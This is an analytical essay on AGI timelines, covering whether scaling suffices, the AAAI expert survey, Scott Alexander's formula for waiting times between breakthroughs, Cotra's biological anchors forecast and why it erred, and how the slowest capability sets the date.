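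Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and says the field has returned to research, "just with big computers". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that scaling would not lead to AGI and that researchers should look for new architectures. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus says OpenAI's chief executive has belatedly come to agree. In the quoted remarks, Altman bet that someone would find a new architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, and he suggested using AI to look for it. He did not say that AGI requires such an architecture.

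Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, comes closer to accepting the premise. In January 2026 he said that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs", according to Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. His examples were continual learning, better memory, and longer or more efficient context windows, though a longer context window may need little more than additional resources. Even so, in June he put AGI at "maybe 2030, plus or minus a year". Dario Amodei of Anthropic is less convinced, and told Patel in February that existing methods might be enough for most of what he expects from AI.

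*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay published by the DeepMind Institute in November 2026, treats scaling and new designs as two routes to more capable AI, alongside cooperation between many agents and AI that improves itself. According to the Russian news report *Что будет после AGI* (2026), the essay describes current models as limited in continual learning, modelling the world, making decisions and forming new concepts. Researchers disagree about whether further work on existing architectures can remove these limits.

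Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, proposes a reason why new concepts might be a lasting obstacle. As 一色 (2026) explains in *Google DeepMindが描く「AGIの次」 超知能に至る4つの経路と6つのボトルネック*, a model trained only on the science that existed before Newton would probably not arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus, gravitation and electromagnetism. If AI has to test each new concept in the physical world before building on it, progress will depend on how fast experiments run, and extra computation will help much less. Lerchner's idea is a hypothesis, and *From AGI to ASI* repeatedly says that nobody can yet tell whether such obstacles would stop progress or only slow it.

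### The AAAI survey

People also cite a survey to show that most experts think current methods are not enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025), and 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The question covered all current AI approaches, not just language models. Someone who answered in early 2025 might have counted reinforcement learning on chains of thought either as a current approach to scale up or as a new idea that scaling alone would not supply. TechSpot describes the question more narrowly, as being about adding computing power and data to current models.

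About 67 percent of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19 percent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. They could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on AI with a physical body. The 76 percent is therefore probably a share of those who chose the AGI questions, and they may have had stronger opinions than the rest.

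The survey's 76 percent is also better evidence of opinion in early 2025 than of opinion now, because nobody appears to have repeated the AGI question since. The panel behind the report worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. According to The Decoder, the panel saw weaknesses in the architectures of the time, including long-term planning, continual learning and memory for particular events. Models have since become much better at long tasks, but continual learning is still in dispute. About 62 percent of respondents estimated that at least half the techniques behind human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. The mathematical results of 2026 are a reason to reconsider that estimate, although many of them used a symbolic proof checker.

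### How long until the next breakthrough?

In May 2026, Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to the argument that AGI is far off. He grants for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI and asks how different a design AGI would need. He pictures AI designs as an evolutionary tree. LeCun thinks AGI may still use deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, but will branch off before language models. Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Each view implies a breakthrough of a certain size, and Alexander uses the time since the last breakthrough of that size to estimate the wait for the next.

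Suppose that a years have passed since that breakthrough, and that today is equally likely to fall at any point in the interval between it and the next. If a fraction f of the interval is over, the whole interval lasts a/f years. More than t years remain if f is smaller than a/(a + t), and since every value of f from 0 to 1 is equally likely,

P(more than t further years) = a / (a + t)

The transformer appeared in 2017, so a is 9. Under the formula, the chance of waiting more than nine years is 9/18, or one half, so the median wait is nine years. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or three quarters, which leaves a 25 percent chance of a breakthrough within three years. Counting from deep learning instead, which took off around 2010, the median is 16 years and the chance reaches 25 percent after a little over five. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs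 another advance of this size should give it a 25 percent chance of arriving in the next three to five years. Many people who expect language models to be enough give similar dates.

The result depends heavily on the starting event. These are the waits for five advances on Alexander's own list:

| Last advance of the size required | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
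| Reasoning models, 2024 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Khoja and Hiscott expected that a breakthrough the size of the first reasoning models would be enough for continual learning, which puts the median wait at two years. Someone who thinks the field went wrong with multi-layer networks gets a median of 59 years. With the transformer as the starting event, the formula gives a one in four chance that the wait will last beyond 2053.

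Forecasters can assume that today is a random point in the interval if they know nothing else about the timing, but they may know more. If breakthroughs happen at a constant average rate, for example, the time since the last one makes no difference, and the chance of waiting more than t years is e^(−t/m), where m is the average gap. Two advances as large as the transformer in the 59 years since 1967 (deep learning and the transformer itself) would make m about 30. That gives a 25 percent chance of another within eight and a half years and a 50 percent chance within about 20. Starting the count in 2010 gives much shorter waits, but people choose that year because a breakthrough happened then, which biases the estimate.

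One objection to Alexander's estimate is that researchers find the easiest ideas first, so the next breakthrough should take longer. He answers that fields also gain researchers, which tends to keep the time between advances roughly constant. He regards his estimate as an upper bound on the wait because AI has gained researchers unusually fast and AI systems are starting to help. However, he also says leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new designs while language models keep improving. If he is right, many of the added researchers have worked on improving the existing design, so they should shorten the search for a replacement by less than if they had all been looking for one.

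The next big advance may also not provide X. A much more efficient way to train networks would be as important as the transformer, but it might not improve continual learning. If only half of such advances would provide X, the chance of getting it within three years falls from 25 percent to about 13.

### Would progress resume at the old rate?

A discovery takes time to become a product. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander attributes most of that delay to building up computing power, which laboratories now have, but researchers also spent years learning to train transformers well. The delay could still be long for a new design that runs inefficiently on today's chips, such as a network that has to process its training text in order.

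Alexander claims that a new design would most likely start where language models stop working, and then improve at the same rate. On this view, a forecaster can extrapolate today's trend even if today's design fails before AGI. He expects laboratories to try the alternatives they already know about and to find one that works within a few months.

Progress has been less continuous when designs changed in the past. The transformer gained more from extra compute than the LSTM did, and reasoning models may also have brought faster progress. If a new design makes progress faster, extrapolating the old trend could give a date that is too late. The date could be too early if a new design is needed and laboratories don't have a suitable one ready.

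The claim is also harder to apply to an ability that the old design lacks entirely. Suppose language models have reached expert level in mathematics but have made no progress at learning on the job. A new design might start at beginner level in both. Its developers would then have to recover the old abilities while improving the new one, and the old trend in mathematics would be little help in predicting how long either would take.

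### Biological anchors

The best-known attempt to forecast AI from computing power is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. She asked when developers could afford to train a model whose copies would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI explains, she estimated how much compute such a model would require with 2020 methods, then projected when better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets would make it affordable. She used the human brain and its evolution as reference points, or anchors, for her compute estimates.

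Three of the anchors differ in what Cotra calls the effective horizon length. This is roughly the amount of data a model has to process before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. She measures it in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the time in which a person would take in the same amount of data. In simplified form,

training compute = compute per subjective second × number of training examples × horizon length

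A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once. If it runs a business, a change of strategy may take a year to show results, so one example lasts about 30 million seconds. Cotra's three ranges were:

| Effective horizon | Typical training compute (operations) | Weight in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
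| 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |

She gave another 25 percent to anchors based on evolution, the genome and a single human lifetime. The remaining 10 percent covered the possibility that every anchor was far too low. Her median date was about 2050, and she put the chance of a date before 2030 at roughly 8 percent.

The horizon length turns the vague claim that AI can't plan for the long term into a numerical requirement. R is 100,000 times larger for the longest range than for the shortest, but it is still finite, so in this framework planning is a difference of degree. Cotra also describes "breakthrough" progress, which would make it feasible to train such an AI where it had been impossible. However, her projection relies mainly on steady improvement, and Epoch AI notes that it leaves out new paradigms.

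Epoch AI suggests treating the forecast as a soft upper bound, because training one enormous model is a brute-force method and researchers may find a better one sooner. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, also values the forecasting method for narrowing the range of dates. But the forecast gives an upper bound only if the training methods of 2020 would work with enough compute. If their design limits some necessary capability, no increase in compute will be enough.

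### What happened to the forecast

According to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, Cotra was nearly right about spending and chip prices but expected algorithms to become only about 30 percent more efficient each year. Epoch AI later estimated the yearly gain at 200 percent, which means efficiency tripled each year. Effective compute therefore grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Increasing effective compute by twelve powers of ten would take 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year, but 12 years at 10.7-fold.

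Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty. Compute would take nine years to rise from the typical level for her shortest range to that for her longest if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and five years if it grew 10.7-fold. So the error in the growth rate mattered at least as much as the difficulty of long-term planning. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which adds the effect of AI on AI research, the estimate for AGI moved to 2030. That date could also be wrong, since the corrected model matches current opinion but has not yet passed a test.

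The mistake came largely from one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a general system, since researchers can't directly measure their progress toward something nobody has built. Later work found that estimates of the rate differ tenfold between tasks, with faster progress on harder ones. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such quantities instead of ranges. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure kept the date late enough to seem respectable. Alexander doubts this, because hardly any other studies of algorithmic progress were available.

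Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected to the method because he expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. He compared this to flight, which no amount of money could have bought in 1900 but which was possible in 1920 because the aeroplane had been invented. Alexander sees no such shift by 2026. He counts only two sharp changes in trend, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in METR's time horizons around 2024. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI would arrive before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because its slow progress led people to find something better. AI would arrive by whichever route was faster, so allowing for new designs should make a forecast like Cotra's earlier.

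### Trend lines that already include new designs

A long trend may already include the effect of past design changes. Genewein and colleagues multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithmic efficiency to get about 11, which they round down to 10. The factor of 3 reflects new architectures and training methods as well as small adjustments. If such changes continue at the same pace, extending the trend already accounts for them, and adding extra growth for the next breakthrough would count it twice.

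Forecasts depend on whether past gains came from many changes or from a few. Suppose efficiency tripled every year for ten years, a total gain of about 59,000-fold, and a single new architecture supplied 300-fold of it. Everything else then supplied about 200-fold, or 1.7-fold a year. A forecaster who expects another architecture of that importance in the next decade can keep projecting 3-fold a year, while one who doesn't should project 1.7-fold. Genewein and colleagues believe that many incremental changes produced most of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of it to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, at least when they measure it against an LSTM at large scale. If they are right, much of the smooth trend comes from two events, which are too few to establish a rate.

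Alexander defends extrapolation in the comments on Astral Codex Ten by pointing to the price of computing, American economic output and the spread of solar panels. These trends lasted for decades while the technology behind them changed, though they are also famous because they lasted. He suggests treating slower-than-trend, on-trend and faster-than-trend progress as equally likely, which he thinks implies about a 66 percent chance of AGI within five to ten years. That reasoning works only if AGI lies on the trend line. Economic output includes the sales of any new industry, so an invention automatically adds to it, but a capabilities index could keep rising through several changes of design without any of them providing continual learning.

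Extending a trend across a future change of design is most reasonable when the trend has already continued through several such changes, the effort behind it is still growing, and the measurements would capture the missing capability. In AI, effort has kept growing, but the number of important past design changes is disputed, and continual learning is poorly measured.

### The slowest capability sets the date

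Most jobs need several capabilities, so AI can't do the whole job until the last one arrives. In an invented example, a job needs accurate reasoning, the ability to finish long tasks, and the ability to learn from months of experience. Trends suggest that reasoning will be good enough in 2028 and long tasks in 2030. Learning from experience needs a discovery, whose timing is assumed to follow Alexander's formula, applied from 2026 with the transformer as the starting event. Developers then need two more years to turn the discovery into a product.

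AI can do the job by 2030 only if someone makes the discovery by 2028. The chance of that is 1 − 9/11, or 18 percent. The last column shows the chances for a forecaster who is unsure whether learning needs a discovery and gives even odds that notes and retraining will be enough by 2030.

| AI can do the whole job by | If learning needs a discovery | If there is a 50% chance that it does |
|---|---|---|
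| 2030 | 18% | 59% |
| 2037 | 50% | 75% |
| 2055 | 75% | 88% |

Even if the trends sped up and both reasoning and long tasks were ready in 2027, the median in the middle column would still be 2037. Averaging progress on the three capabilities would hide this, because the average would rise quickly while AI still couldn't do the job. Most of the difference between the columns comes from the premise that X needs a change of design, so evidence about that premise can change the forecast more than a better estimate of the trends can.

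The forecast also depends on how many discoveries are needed. If the job needed two independent discoveries, each with the same waiting time, the chance of having both within nine years would be 25 percent, and the median date would move from 2037 to about 2050. Hassabis's forecast of AGI around 2030 implies that the one or two breakthroughs he has in mind will come much faster than this formula suggests, or that they are smaller than the transformer. He may have good reasons to think so, since he can see his own company's unpublished research.

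An employer can automate part of a job before AI can do all of it, though. If a person keeps the part that depends on months of experience, AI could take over the rest in 2030. Genewein and colleagues expect the tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them.
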